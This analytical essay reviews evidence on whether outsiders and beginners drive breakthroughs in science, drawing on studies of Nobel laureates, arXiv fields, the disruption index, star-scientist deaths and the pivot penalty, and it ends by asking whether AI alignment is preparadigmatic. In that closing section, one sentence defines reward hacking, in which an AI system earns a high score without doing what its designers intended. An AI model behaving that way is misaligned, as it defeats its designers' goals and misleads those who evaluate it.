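The directory also misses some outsiders. A cosmic-ray physicist who flew one X-ray detector in 1965 and still called himself a physicist in 1974 may not appear in it, while a student who trained in the new specialty and stayed will. *Glimpsing an invisible universe*, a history of the specialty, has a chapter called "Migrants and money", which suggests that the missing group may have been substantial. The records could therefore make the field look younger and more home-grown than it was.

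Age and newness to a field are hard to separate in data like these. In 1984 Simonton published a mathematical model of creative careers in which output depends more on professional age than on years since birth. The model's forecast for outsiders depends on whether professional age is counted from their first research of any kind or from their entry into the new field. A physicist who turns to X-ray astronomy at 50 is already past mid-career by the first count but has a beginner's prospects by the second. Data on new graduates can't show which count is right, because both counts start at the same time for them.

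### Physics during the quantum revolution

Jones and Weinberg studied Nobel laureates and found that the ages of great achievement vary more over time than between fields. Their study covers physics in the 1920s, a mature field that was replacing its foundations, which is the kind of episode Kuhn had in mind.

"Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity" (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) covers 525 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine. Before 1905, people under 40 did about two-thirds of the prizewinning work, and people under 30 did about a fifth. In physics, the estimated shares peaked at 31 per cent for people under 30, in 1923, and at 78 per cent for people under 40, in 1934. By 2000, physicists under 40 did only about 19 per cent of the prizewinning work in their field, and those under 30 did almost none.

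This fits Kuhn's sentence about the very young and provides some of the systematic investigation that he said was missing. But the data on laureates give only b, the young people's share of the breakthroughs. We also need their share of active physicists to calculate R, the ratio of their breakthrough rate to their elders'. If 60 per cent of active physicists in 1934 were under 40, R was about 2.4. If 78 per cent were, the same as their share of the breakthroughs, R was 1. Quantum physics was certainly attracting students, which would have raised the young people's share of physicists and so lowered R.

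Jones and Weinberg linked these ages to the fact that prizewinners in the quantum years had finished their training earlier and more of them did theoretical work, which people tend to do younger than experiments. So the young may have done well because the revolution left them less to learn. The ages are also consistent with the explanation Kuhn would give, that the young were less committed to the older ideas.

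Youth is also a poor guide to who was an outsider. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he wrote his first paper on quantum mechanics, but he was already well connected, having studied theoretical physics in Munich with Arnold Sommerfeld, a leading authority on the older quantum theory. Paul Dirac was arguably slightly more of an outsider because his first degree was in electrical engineering, but he then took a degree in mathematics and a doctorate at Cambridge. The laureates' ages are evidence about beginners in a mature field in crisis, and we can learn little from them about outsiders or about fields that don't yet have a paradigm.

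### Seventy-two fields on arXiv

A larger study, *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2021), follows fields from their first papers. It uses 1.46 million papers posted by 2018 to arXiv, an online repository that opened in 1991. Authors choose each paper's subject tags from a fixed list, and the study treats each tag as a field.

Of 175 tags, 72 met its conditions. Each had at least ten years of activity and a single peak, with at least three years of data on either side. For each field, Singh and colleagues took the yearly share of all arXiv papers and fitted a curve that rises quickly and falls slowly:

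G(t) = (1/β) × e^(−z) × e^(−e^(−z)), where z = (t − α)/β

Here t is the number of years since the field's first paper, α is the year of the peak, and β sets how spread out the curve is. Replacing t with z puts every field on the same timescale, so a field that rose and fell in ten years can be compared with one that took thirty. The creation stage covers the first 2.5 per cent of the area under the curve, adoption runs from 2.5 to 16 per cent, the peak stage from 16 to 50, early decay from 50 to 84, and late decay covers the rest. If a field peaks in year 10 and β is 4, the creation stage ends a little before year 5 and late decay begins around year 17.

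| Average | Creation stage | Late decay |
|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | 2 | 4.5 |
| Tags per paper | 2.36 | 2.05 |
| Tags per paper in the authors' own records | 2.13 | 1.91 |
| Different tags in an author's whole record | 16.9 | 7.9 |
| Papers in an author's whole record | 55 | 27 |
| Position of the paper in an author's record | 8% | 60% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that small teams of interdisciplinary, early-career authors create fields, and that larger and more specialised teams work in them later.

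The early-career part of this looks like an artefact. They measure an author's career stage by

s = (n − 1)/(N − 1)

where n is the paper's place in the author's arXiv record and N is the total number of papers in it up to 2018. Imagine a researcher who posts exactly one paper a year from 1993 to 2018. The paper from 1995 is the third of 26, so s is 2/25, or 8 per cent. The paper from 2008 is the sixteenth, so s is 15/25, or 60 per cent. These are the study's figures for creation and late decay, and this imaginary researcher has done nothing except go on working.

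If a researcher was 60 in 1993 and had been publishing in journals since the 1950s, arXiv wouldn't show those earlier papers. Most of the 72 tags first appeared in arXiv's early years, so the creation stage of a typical field falls near the start of almost everyone's arXiv record. Singh and colleagues compared their results with chance by shuffling each field's papers between stages 50 times. But shuffling breaks the link with both the calendar and the field's stage, so the comparison can't show which of them matters.

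The finding about interdisciplinary authors has a similar weakness. Early authors used an average of 16.9 different tags over their whole records and late ones used 7.9, but the early authors also had about twice as many papers. Dividing the averages gives about 0.31 different tags per paper for early authors and 0.29 for late ones. This calculation is crude, because people tend to add fewer new tags as they publish more, but it suggests that much of the difference comes from the early authors' longer records. The count also includes tags that authors used after the paper in question, so it can't be used to distinguish someone who worked in fifteen other fields before entering this one from someone who started here and worked in fifteen others later.

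Survivorship bias makes this problem worse because Singh and colleagues could reliably identify only authors who had registered an ORCID, a personal identifier introduced in 2012. An author from 1994 who has one was probably still publishing two decades later. People who tried a new field in 1994, failed and left research are mostly missing from the data, as they are from the famous stories.

The figures for tags per paper don't depend on the length of any author's record. Early papers carried about 15 per cent more tags than late ones. The study also measured the distance between a paper's tags, based on how often authors combine them, and found that early papers joined more distant subjects than chance would predict. This excess had disappeared by the peak stage. Papers in a field's early years therefore seem to mix subjects more, which is the study's best evidence that imported ideas matter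 more at the start.

How early is still uncertain, because a tag's age can differ from its field's age. One of the 72 is combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, which is centuries old. Its creation stage on arXiv is when combinatorialists began posting there. "Decay" can mislead too, because it means a falling share of a repository that doubled in size about every six years. A field that goes from 500 of 10,000 papers to 1,000 of 40,000 over twelve years has doubled its output, but its share has halved.

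None of these numbers measures how outsiders did relative to incumbents. Papers received the most citations in the adoption stage, before the peak, and Singh and colleagues suggest that these may be foundational works that drew others to the field. They don't say whether outsiders wrote the highly cited ones. Finding out would require dividing authors at each stage into those who had published elsewhere first and those who hadn't, and comparing how their papers did. That would be difficult in the creation stage even with perfect records, because nobody has been in the field for long. arXiv also requires an existing member to vouch for new contributors, so some outsiders may never have been able to post.

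### Teams with many beginners

In *Beginner's Charm*, Kamal and Baten (2025) studied people who had never published before. Using about 29 million papers from 1941 to 2020, they divided authors into beginners (in the year of their first publication), early-career researchers (one to ten years past it), and seniors.

They scored each paper with the *disruption index*, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. The idea is that a paper which replaces its predecessors makes it unnecessary to cite them. The formula is

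D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

where Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. D runs from −1 to 1.

Papers with a larger share of beginners were more disruptive by this measure, and papers with a larger share of seniors were less so. The correlation for beginners was 0.11, so their share accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation between papers. But the correlation was positive in all eight decades and all nineteen disciplines, and within nearly every team size the average score rose steadily with the share of beginners. Teams made up entirely of beginners scored highest.

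Kamal and Baten didn't separate young fields from old ones. Their closest comparison is between disciplines, since computer science hardly existed in 1941, when mathematics and physics were already very old. The correlations were 0.119 for computer science, 0.118 for mathematics and 0.114 for physics, so there is no sign of a difference. This is a weak test, because each figure pools eighty years and 45 per cent of all the papers in the study date from its last decade, by which time computer science had textbooks and large departments. The correlation rose from 0.04 in the 1940s to 0.14 in the 2010s, but a paper's date doesn't show how old its field was, since both decades contained young and old fields.

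The study has no category for outsiders either. A physicist with a hundred papers counts as a senior when she publishes her first paper in biology. If outsiders like her are more disruptive than incumbents, they raise the average for seniors and make the beginners' lead look smaller. The results are therefore evidence about the effect of freedom from commitment, but provide hardly any about the effect of ideas brought from other fields.

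A paper's score also differs from a person's rate of success. Beginners published an average of 1.18 papers in their first year, while people in their second year published 1.68. To produce as many important papers per person in a year, beginners would need each paper to be about 1.4 times as likely to become important. Simonton studied the careers of ten distinguished psychologists and found that the proportion of their work that became important stayed roughly constant as they aged. If that holds more widely, people have more successes in the years when they write more papers, and beginners start at a disadvantage.

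Kamal and Baten checked their main result with a measure that looks only at what a paper cites. They took every pair of journals in its reference list and compared how often earlier papers had cited the two together with how often they would have done so by chance:

z = (O − μ)/σ

Here O is the observed number, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation across randomly rewired citation networks. If earlier papers combined two journals 5 times and chance predicts 20 with a standard deviation of 5, z is −3 and the pairing is unusual. A paper's score is the median z over all its journal pairs. Beginner-heavy teams made more unusual combinations. They also cited less popular work, though it wasn't noticeably older or newer.

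Unusual references can come from originality or from not knowing the standard ones, and either is plausible in a student's first paper. Papers with more beginners received fewer citations overall, although the most disruptive of them were well cited.

### The dispute over the index

Two groups criticized the disruption index in 2026, for different reasons. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, kept the idea behind the index but objected to how it is calculated, because it tends to fall when a paper lists more references, whatever the paper contains.

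A small invented example shows why. Ten later papers cite a paper whose only reference is an article A. Six of the ten don't cite A and four do, while another ten papers cite A alone. The score is

(6 − 4)/(6 + 4 + 10) = 0.10

Now suppose that the author had also cited a popular handbook. Two of the six papers happen to cite the handbook too, and so do 80 papers that have nothing else to do with the matter. The score becomes

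(4 − 6)/(4 + 6 + 90) = −0.02

The paper has gone from disruptive to slightly the reverse because its author was more thorough.

Huang and Xie found that, across 47 million papers, the average disruption score falls steeply as the reference list grows, turns negative at about 11 references, reaches its lowest point at about 30 and then stays near zero. Larger teams cite more papers, so they score lower. When Huang and Xie deleted references at random until every team size had the same mix of list lengths, larger teams scored higher. They call this a diagnosis of the index and don't claim that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive.

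They then proposed a replacement that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. In the example, the score against A is still 0.10, and the score against the handbook is (8 − 2)/(8 + 2 + 80), or about 0.07. The average is 0.08, so citing the handbook lowers the paper's score only slightly.

Huang and Xie tested both measures on 1,469 papers that experts had singled out, including Nobel Prize papers and milestones chosen by the journal *Physical Review*. They calculated how often a randomly chosen recognised paper would score above a randomly chosen ordinary one, where chance would give 50 per cent. With the replacement, the rate was 94 to 98 per cent on each of the six lists. With the standard index, it was 73 per cent on the Nobel papers, 40 per cent on the *Physical Review* milestones and 26 per cent on *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, so recognised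 papers on the last two lists scored below ordinary ones more often than above them.

Fame may account for part of the replacement measure's success, though the standard index's failures are harder to explain away. Suppose 10,000 papers cite a prizewinning paper and 100 cite one of its references, with 50 papers citing both. The score against that reference is 0.985 because far more papers cite the prizewinner. A measure that rewards papers for being cited much more than their sources will be good at finding famous papers, whether or not they overturned anything.

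Huang and Xie didn't test beginners, but their criticism also applies to Kamal and Baten's result, because Kamal and Baten compared teams of the same size but not papers with the same number of references. They also found that beginner-heavy teams cite less popular work, and the handbook example shows how leaving out a popular reference can raise a score. So some of the beginners' advantage could come from their reading habits rather than from new ideas. Repeating the analysis on papers with equally long reference lists would show how much of the advantage remains.

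With reference lists equalised, a pair of authors is no more likely than a larger team to disrupt science. Singh and colleagues found small teams in new fields and took this as support for the view that small teams disrupt science while large ones develop it, but a field's early papers may have few authors for ordinary reasons, such as that few people work in it yet.

In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) criticized a 2026 *Science* article in which Cui and colleagues analyzed more than 12 million scientists and found that older scientists were less disruptive. Cui and colleagues had also found that among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least forty years, the chance of producing a paper in the top tenth for disruption fell sharply with career age.

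Larrègue and Gingras argue that the index detects changes in what people cite, which can happen for many reasons. A paper can score 0.33 from just three later papers, if two cite it without its references and one cites both. They also reanalysed the article's data by country. The share of disruptive papers was highest in Iraq (57.5 per cent) and Nigeria (56 per cent). It was 26.9 per cent in China, although scientists in all three countries had been publishing for about the same time on average, between 5.2 and 5.5 years. Few people believe that Iraq is twice as innovative as China. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect the citing habits of small or underfunded research systems, or the replacement of international references with local ones.

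This is a serious objection to treating the index as a measure of breakthroughs, but it less clearly refutes the age result. Countries differ in many ways that affect citations, whereas the age result is based on comparing the same 64,385 scientists when young and old. Something about their papers changes as they age. Larrègue and Gingras accept that younger researchers cite differently from their seniors, but call anything beyond this speculation.

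They would presumably be unimpressed by Huang and Xie's replacement too, since they say that science studies need a clearer concept of innovation before anyone builds a better index. That seems too strict, because people can check a measure against cases they already agree on without first agreeing on a definition. Huang and Xie did roughly this with prizewinning papers, mostly from established sciences. A measure that finds those papers may still fail in a young field with no prizes and no agreement about its best work.

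### Outsiders' references and young fields

The index has a further problem for anyone who wants to use it on outsiders, who tend to cite the literature they know. Suppose that a physicist and a biologist each publish a paper in biology, and that 20 later papers cite each one. The physicist's references are mostly physics, so only 2 of the 20 also cite any of them. The biologist's references are standard in the field, so 12 of the 20 do. If another 30 papers cite only the references in each case, the scores are

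(18 − 2)/50 = 0.32 for the physicist
(8 − 12)/50 = −0.08 for the biologist

The two papers could be equally good and original, but the physicist's looks disruptive because biologists don't read physics journals. A real physics reference might be cited by far more than 30 papers, which would pull the score towards zero but leave it positive. Scoring against one reference at a time doesn't remove the problem, because few papers would cite both the physics reference and the physicist's paper.

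Comparing young fields with old ones raises a similar difficulty. Early papers in a new field have few predecessors to cite, so they cite work from other fields or cite very little. Later papers in the field cite these early papers but not their outside sources, which raises the scores of outsiders, beginners and the few incumbents alike. A high average score in a young field is therefore weak evidence that its members are replacing anything, especially if the field has no established paradigm.

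The finding about unusual combinations of journals does not rely on the arithmetic that Huang and Xie criticised, and neither does the finding that early arXiv papers join distant subjects. Both measure what goes into a paper, so neither can distinguish a correct paper from a wrong one. A team of physicists and biologists can combine two literatures in a way nobody has tried and still be wrong, as Gamow was about the genetic code.

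## Natural experiments and problem contests in established fields

Outsiders choose when to enter a field, so it's hard to tell whether they make it more productive or just arrive when it is about to become so. Events they didn't choose can help separate these explanations. Economists have used the deaths of eminent scientists and the retraction of papers in this way, and have looked at the COVID-19 pandemic for similar clues. Companies have also run contests to solve stated problems that anyone could enter, and the contest records include the people who lost. All this evidence comes from established fields, so applying it to a young one means working out which features of an established field the outsiders relied on.

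### When an eminent scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens to a research area when one of its leading figures dies. They began with 12,935 elite American life scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession, whom they chose by grants, citations, patents, prizes and academy memberships. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61, and about two-fifths died suddenly.

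The economists defined a star's area by subject matter rather than by citations or co-authorship, because they wanted to see whether those two things changed after the star's death. They started with each paper from the star's last five years on which the star was the last author, which in the life sciences usually means the head of the laboratory. They then found related articles with an algorithm from PubMed, the American index of medical research, which compares the words in titles and abstracts and the keywords that professional indexers assign. Each paper and its related articles made up one subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, was last author on 12 papers in his final five years, so he had 12 subfields. One of them, built around a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, contains 72 related articles.

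The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields between them. For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues found papers in the same journal and year whose last author was a living star. They kept those with a similar number of authors, similar citations and a star of similar age. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The matching produced 31,142 control subfields, which had grown at about the same pace as the subfields of the stars who died, until the deaths.

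Their model for the number of articles in a subfield each year was

expected articles = exp(β₁ × After + β₂ × After × Died + a + t + s)

After is 1 in the years following the death and 0 before it. For a control subfield, the date used is the death date of the star it is matched with. Died is 1 only for subfields that lost their star. The terms a, t and s allow for the subfield's age, the calendar year and permanent differences between subfields. The effect of the death is β₂, which corresponds to a change of 100 × (e^β₂ − 1) per cent.

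β₂ was 0.082 (an increase of 8.6 per cent) for scientists who had never written a paper with the star, and −0.232 (a fall of 20.7 per cent) for the star's former co-authors. The total rose by about 5 per cent, which is too small to distinguish confidently from no change. The increase among non-collaborators was concentrated in the articles that became most cited.

| Citation rank of the article, for its year | Change in articles by non-collaborators |
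|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 per cent | +38% |

The first three changes could easily be due to chance, but the last three are too big for that. Suppose non-collaborators would have written 1,000 articles if the star had lived, 20 of them in the top 1 per cent. If the star dies, they write about 1,086, with about 27.5 in the top 1 per cent. So about 7.5 of the 86 extra articles are in the top 1 per cent, or nearly 9 per cent of them, compared with 2 per cent of the original 1,000.

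Azoulay and colleagues then checked how much of each author's earlier work belonged to the subfield. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in it. These people weren't necessarily new to research, so they fit the usual meaning of an outsider, but many probably came from closely related fields. A subfield had only about 76 articles on average at the time of the death, and the authors whose records the economists could trace were American medical faculty or recipients of federal health grants. A yeast geneticist who takes up a different question about yeast could count as an outsider here, though that is a much smaller change than Max Delbrück's move from theoretical physics to phage.

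### Outsiders without a crisis

Kuhn expected newcomers to do well when a paradigm was failing. Azoulay and colleagues chose to study the life sciences partly because they regard the field as normal science, settled since molecular biologists accepted a common account of how information passes from DNA to proteins. The star scientists' deaths did not depend on a crisis in their subfields, and outsiders still made more highly cited contributions afterwards.

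Scores on a version of the disruption index also gave no sign that the outsiders had displaced earlier approaches. They worked on the subfield's mainstream questions, close to the star's own topics, but the growth came from articles that cited nothing from within the subfield. It was larger for articles that drew on recent work. This looks more like importing ideas than escaping from a failed paradigm, since the newcomers shared the basic commitments of biology with the people already there.

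These results don't provide R, the ratio of the outsiders' rate of important contributions to the incumbents'. The economists counted published articles and had no record of outsiders who tried to enter and gave up. They compared each subfield with similar ones whose star was still alive, where outsiders were already active. About half the articles with authors they could trace came from people with no earlier work in the subfield. So the extra articles were unusually good compared with an ordinary mixture of work by outsiders and incumbents.

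It's also unclear what had kept the extra outsiders away. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on a federal grant panel in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal, so most weren't blocking rivals directly. Entry rose by about 13 per cent in the subfields of stars with above-median citations and by about 4 per cent in the others. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders didn't want to challenge a dominant figure. But eminence wasn't randomly assigned, so the subfields of eminent stars may have differed in other ways.

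The same problem affects their evidence about close-knit fields. Looking only at the more eminent stars, they compared subfields by how similar the articles were, how often the articles cited one another, and how tightly co-authorships clustered.

| Measure of closeness | Growth in looser subfields | Growth in closer subfields |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of articles | 22% | 7% |
| Citations within the subfield | 17% | 10% |
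| Clustering of co-authors | 14% | 7% |

Outsiders entered the looser subfields more by every measure, but Azoulay and colleagues report that the differences weren't statistically significant at conventional levels. They call the evidence tentative, and it doesn't establish that narrow or cliquish fields keep outsiders out.

Even if the pattern is real, its implications for a young field are unclear. A preparadigmatic field with a dozen members may be socially close-knit, which would discourage outsiders, but its members may also disagree about the basics, which would let outsiders in.

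Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping by a dominant figure could also help a new field, because shared assumptions and methods let researchers build on each other's results, but they had no data on this. Their suggestion resembles Kuhn's view that a field makes little cumulative progress until its members stop arguing about foundations. If the suggestion is right, the policy implied by their results for a mature field could be wrong for a new one.

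The outsiders who entered the subfield didn't publish more papers or win more grants overall, so their new work at least partly replaced work they would have done in other subfields. The subfield gained some highly cited papers, but science as a whole may have gained much less.

### The pivot penalty

What moving costs the researcher is the subject of a 2025 paper in *Nature* by Hill, Yin and colleagues, *The Pivot Penalty in Research*. They measured how far each new paper departed from its author's recent work by comparing the journals it cited with those the author had cited in the previous three years. If u lists how often the author's earlier papers cited each journal and v does the same for the new paper, then

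pivot size = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The pivot size is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the author's earlier papers, and 1 if it cites none of those journals. Suppose an author's earlier papers cited journal A eight times and journal B six times, and the new paper cites A three times and journal C four times. The pivot size is 1 − (8 × 3)/(10 × 5), or 0.52. For a paper with several authors, Hill and colleagues averaged the authors' pivot sizes.

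They applied this to 37 million papers and counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Impact fell as pivot size rose. Papers with the smallest pivots received about 30 per cent more citations than the average for their field and year, while those with the largest received about 55 per cent fewer. Researchers also found it harder to publish large pivots. Nearly all preprints with the smallest pivots later became published articles, but only two-thirds of those with the largest did. The pattern also held for patents.

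Researchers can change topic without leaving their field, so a pivot doesn't always make them outsiders. But when they published in a field that was new to them, their average pivot size rose from about 0.5 to about 0.7, an increase that Hill and colleagues estimate is associated with a drop of about 40 per cent in the chance of a hit. If researchers who stay in their field count as incumbents, R is roughly 0.6, counted per paper instead of per person. On this measure, outsiders in general are at a disadvantage.

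Papers with small pivots were three to seven times as likely as those with large ones to pass citation thresholds from the top 10 per cent to the top 0.1 per cent, and the gap was wider at the higher thresholds. These citations therefore don't suggest that outsiders fail more often but also produce more of the very best work. However, citations are an imperfect guide to originality, and even the top 0.1 per cent includes many papers that no one would call a new paradigm.

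Earlier research had found that high-impact papers usually add a few unusual combinations of cited journals to a mostly conventional base. Papers with large pivots tended to have the unusual combinations, as one would expect of imported ideas, but to lack the conventional base, which may be part of the reason for the penalty. It seems an outsider could get that base from a collaborator, as Delbrück did from Emory Ellis. Yet the penalty persisted in large and small teams, with and without new co-authors, so having colleagues doesn't remove it, and it also persisted among younger and older researchers.

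People might also pivot because their old work was going badly, in which case the move wouldn't be the cause of the poor results. To test this, Hill and colleagues looked at scientists who had cited a paper that its journal later retracted. They excluded the retracted paper's authors and compared the remaining scientists with similar ones who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the scientists who had cited the retracted paper moved further from their earlier work, and their hit rate fell.

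This is better evidence that moving to a new subject hurts researchers, but the retraction may have harmed them in two ways, by pushing them towards unfamiliar subjects and by making some of what they knew worthless. An outsider who leaves a healthy field with a useful method has to deal only with the unfamiliar subject.

### A new subject in 2020

The pandemic comes closer to a young field, because in 2020 nobody had spent years studying COVID-19. Researchers from many disciplines turned to it at once, and Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers on it from that year. They acknowledge that the pandemic wasn't a natural experiment like the retractions, since it affected all of science and left no untouched group. Instead they compared COVID papers with other papers from the same year, including papers by the same people. It was too early to count citations, so they scored each paper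 by how often its journal had published hits.

Larger pivots still went with lower scores among the COVID papers, even after the researchers adjusted for the authors' earlier impact and career stage, team size, new collaborators and funding. Having worked on something close to COVID-19 was therefore still an advantage, even though the subject was new to everyone. That makes sense because virologists and epidemiologists already had methods that applied to the new virus. COVID-19 was a new subject for several mature fields, unlike a field with no accepted methods.

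The penalty may have been less consistent across fields for COVID papers. Larger pivots went with lower scores in 89.5 per cent of fields for non-COVID papers from 2020, but in only 59.5 per cent for COVID papers. However, a field needed only 20 papers to be counted, and in samples that small the direction of the relationship is partly due to chance. Chance alone would pull the figure towards 50 per cent, so the comparison can't show that outsiders had an easier time with the new subject.

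Hill and colleagues also compared disciplines, periods, career stages, teams and sources of funding. None of these comparisons sorts destination fields by age, so how the penalty differs between young and old fields is still unknown. The closest clue is that the penalty has grown over time in 88 per cent of scientific fields. Benjamin Jones, who also worked on the study, has a theory of the burden of knowledge that would explain this trend. The theory also implies a smaller penalty in a young field with little accumulated knowledge. But many other things have changed over time, including how people cite.

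Ten small fields were exceptions to the rule that larger pivots have less impact, and the three biggest of these were branches of computer science. The reason is probably how computer scientists publish, rather than younger disciplines being more welcoming to outsiders. Computer scientists publish heavily in conference proceedings, which the databases treat as a different journal every year, so an author who cites the same conference two years running can appear to have pivoted. The larger branches of computer science showed the usual penalty.

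In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer thought the working paper under-explored the benefits of pivoting, questioned its use of journals to measure pivoting, and suggested the timing of rewards as another possible explanation. The published study addresses some of these points. The penalty remained when Hill and colleagues used 154 field categories instead of journals, and it was similar whether they counted citations over two, five or ten years. Even a ten-year window would have missed an idea that took as long to win acceptance as Wegener's.

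### Problems open to anyone

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way of finding longitude at sea. The act specified the accuracy required, with the strictest standard allowing an error of half a degree, and created a board to judge the entries. Isaac Newton, who advised the board, insisted that only an astronomical solution would work. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, solved the problem with a clock.

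Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, use this story to introduce a modern version of the same arrangement. The company InnoCentive posted scientific problems on behalf of other firms and offered prizes for solutions. The study covers 166 problems that research staff at 26 firms in ten countries had failed to solve. InnoCentive sent the problems to a network of up to 80,000 scientists, more than 12,000 of whom expressed interest. Reviewers judged the solutions without knowing who had sent them.

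Solvers in these contests were more likely to win the further they rated a problem from their own field of expertise. Jeppesen and Lakhani call this distance technical marginality. They distinguish it from being on the edge of the scientific establishment, for which they used being a woman as a rough proxy. Women also won more often than men. The two effects were independent, so a woman working in the problem's own field could benefit from the second without being an outsider to that field.

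Jeppesen and Lakhani explain the advantage of distance by the way people represent problems. Someone who describes a circle of radius 5 around the origin in ordinary coordinates writes

x² + y² = 25

In polar coordinates, which give a point's distance and direction from the origin, the same circle is simply

r = 5

For a rectangle, ordinary coordinates are much easier. Neither system is better in general, but a person who knows only one will find some easy problems hard. In one cited case, a physicist used principles from electromagnetism to solve a chemical engineering problem that had held up a firm for a long time.

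This is the most direct evidence for an outsider advantage in any of the studies, because the contests recorded losing entries as well as winning ones. But the problems were selected, because the firms had already tried them and presumably didn't post the ones their own chemists could solve. If the field in the earlier ten-question example posted only the questions that all its incumbents had wrong, a newcomer would do better on them than another incumbent, despite knowing less overall. Outsiders could therefore have an advantage on problems that incumbents can't solve and still do worse on all the others.

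The solvers were also selected, because anyone could read a problem, quickly decide it was hopeless and move on without the failure counting against them. People from distant fields who submitted a solution probably had a particular reason to think their methods would work. The solvers themselves judged how far the problem was from their own field, so the result reflects how foreign the problem felt to them, which may differ from how far apart the fields are.

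### Recognising a problem that fits

Papers with large pivots do worse on average, outsiders add highly cited papers when a star scientist dies, and distant solvers are more likely to win contests. All three results can be true of the same population of outsiders, depending on which outsiders choose to work on a problem, though they look contradictory as answers to whether outsiders are better.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 outsiders might work on a problem in some field. Twenty of them happen to know a method that suits it and would each have a 30 per cent chance of solving it. The other 980 would each have a 0.1 per cent chance, and an incumbent would have a 2 per cent chance.

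| Outsiders who work on the problem | Successful outsiders expected | Success per outsider | Ratio to incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 7.0 | 0.7% | 0.35 |
| Only the 20 with a suitable method | 6.0 | 30% | 15 |
| Those 20 and 180 who wrongly think theirs suits | 6.2 | 3.1% | 1.5 |

The outsiders and their abilities are the same in every row. They do much worse than incumbents if they move into the field without knowing whether their methods fit, but much better if only those whose methods fit volunteer. Whether outsiders have an advantage depends largely on whether they can tell in advance that they have something useful to offer.

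A posted problem makes this easier. A physicist can read a precise description of the problem and see whether electromagnetism applies, without spending three years learning chemistry. People making large pivots often have less to go on, especially when an event such as a retraction pushes them out of their old subject before they have found a new one that suits them. The entrants in the star-death study were probably somewhere in between. They didn't have a posted problem, but the subfield's main questions were well known, and the entrants worked close to those questions.

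Jeppesen and Lakhani call a clear statement of the problem and a criterion for solutions the "sine qua non" of solving problems through contests. They borrow a distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems from Herbert Simon, an economist who pioneered research on problem-solving. A well-structured problem has a definite starting point and known tests for a solution. An ill-structured problem lacks these, and people can't safely divide it among specialists because they don't know how its parts affect each other. Most real problems begin ill-structured, and someone has to do a lot of work before they are ready to post.

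A preparadigmatic field is short of these things. Its schools disagree about which problems are basic, so an outsider can't easily find out whether a method fits. They also disagree about what counts as a solution, so there may be no judge everyone accepts. And the field has little conventional knowledge for an outsider to combine with imported ideas. An outsider there will often be in the situation described in the first or third row of the table.

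The lack of a judge also hurts incumbents. It hurts outsiders more only if reviewers fall back on reputation or familiarity. Blind review prevented this in the contests, but hiding names helps much less when the reviewers all belong to one school and can recognise an unfamiliar approach from the first page.

Some young fields contain well-specified problems, such as which amino acid poly-U coded for or where a Leyden jar stored its charge. A field without a shared paradigm could post such problems publicly and benefit from outsiders as InnoCentive's clients did, even if its members disagreed about everything else.

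A contest risks using the wrong criterion. The elegant genetic code proposed in 1957 would have won a contest to explain why there are 20 amino acids, but it was wrong. InnoCentive's clients avoided this because their chemists knew enough to specify what a solution had to do, although they couldn't find one. Incumbents therefore did an essential part of the work before any outsider saw the problem. In a preparadigmatic field, most of the work of specifying what a solution must do remains, and the contests can't show whether outsiders would be good at it.

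## Whether AI alignment is a preparadigmatic field

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend, including future systems more capable than today's. Some look for a mathematical theory of goal-directed behaviour, while others run experiments on existing language models.

People in AI alignment often call the field preparadigmatic. If they're right, an outsider who joins will find few well-specified problems and no universally accepted judge of solutions. But alignment researchers disagree about the label, partly because they have different parts of the field in mind.

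### Kuhn's signs of maturity

Kuhn associated a field's first paradigm with specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum. He also expected rival schools to fade and researchers to agree on which problems matter. They would write short papers that only their colleagues can read, instead of books that any educated person can follow.

Alignment still has rival schools. Researchers in *agent foundations* want to understand what an agent is before anyone tries to align one, whereas researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study the internals of trained neural networks to see how they compute. According to *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), there is no typical alignment research, and most people in the field don't do real alignment research. Members of the optical schools probably had a similar opinion of one another's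 work.

Researchers agree more about problems. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit it with turning philosophers' worries into a technical agenda. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) listed problems in their own specialty in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They worked at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at non-profits, and at universities including Harvard and MIT, so the list doesn't come from a single school of thought. Even in agent foundations, Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* describes a cluster of problems that people generally agree on, though there are no agreed concepts or methods for solving them.

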